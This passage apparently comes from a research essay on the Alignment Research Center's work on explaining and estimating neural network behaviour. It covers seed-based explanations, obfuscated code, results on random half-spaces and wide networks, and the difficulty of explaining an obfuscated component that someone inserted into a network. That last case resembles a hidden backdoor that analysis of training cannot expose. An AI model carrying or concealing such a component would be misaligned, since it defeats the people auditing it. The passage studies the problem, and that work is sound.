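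Another of ARC's ideas comes close to treating the seed as an explanation. The estimator would receive a much shorter program that rebuilds $\theta$ and then runs it, and would analyse that program instead of $\theta$. If $\theta$ is obfuscated code generated from a seed, the shorter program contains the unobfuscated program in readable form. But ARC requires the rebuilding to take time proportional to the length of $\theta$, and known obfuscators are probably too slow for that. ARC also doesn't know whether one could find such short programs during training.

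So far, ARC has reported an algorithm that is competitive with sampling for estimating the volume cut out by random half-spaces, and another for wide random networks, though the proof for the second is still in draft. It has also made partial progress on networks with one trained layer. The random cases have no structure to explain, so $\pi$ can be empty.

A component that somebody obfuscated elsewhere and inserted into the network is harder to explain. The seed that produced it isn't part of the training seed, so watching the training doesn't help. ARC's principle still holds formally, because for any fixed training procedure there is an explainer with the plain version of the component already built in. But perhaps only the person who inserted the component could write that explainer down. Rogaway described the same difficulty for hash functions.
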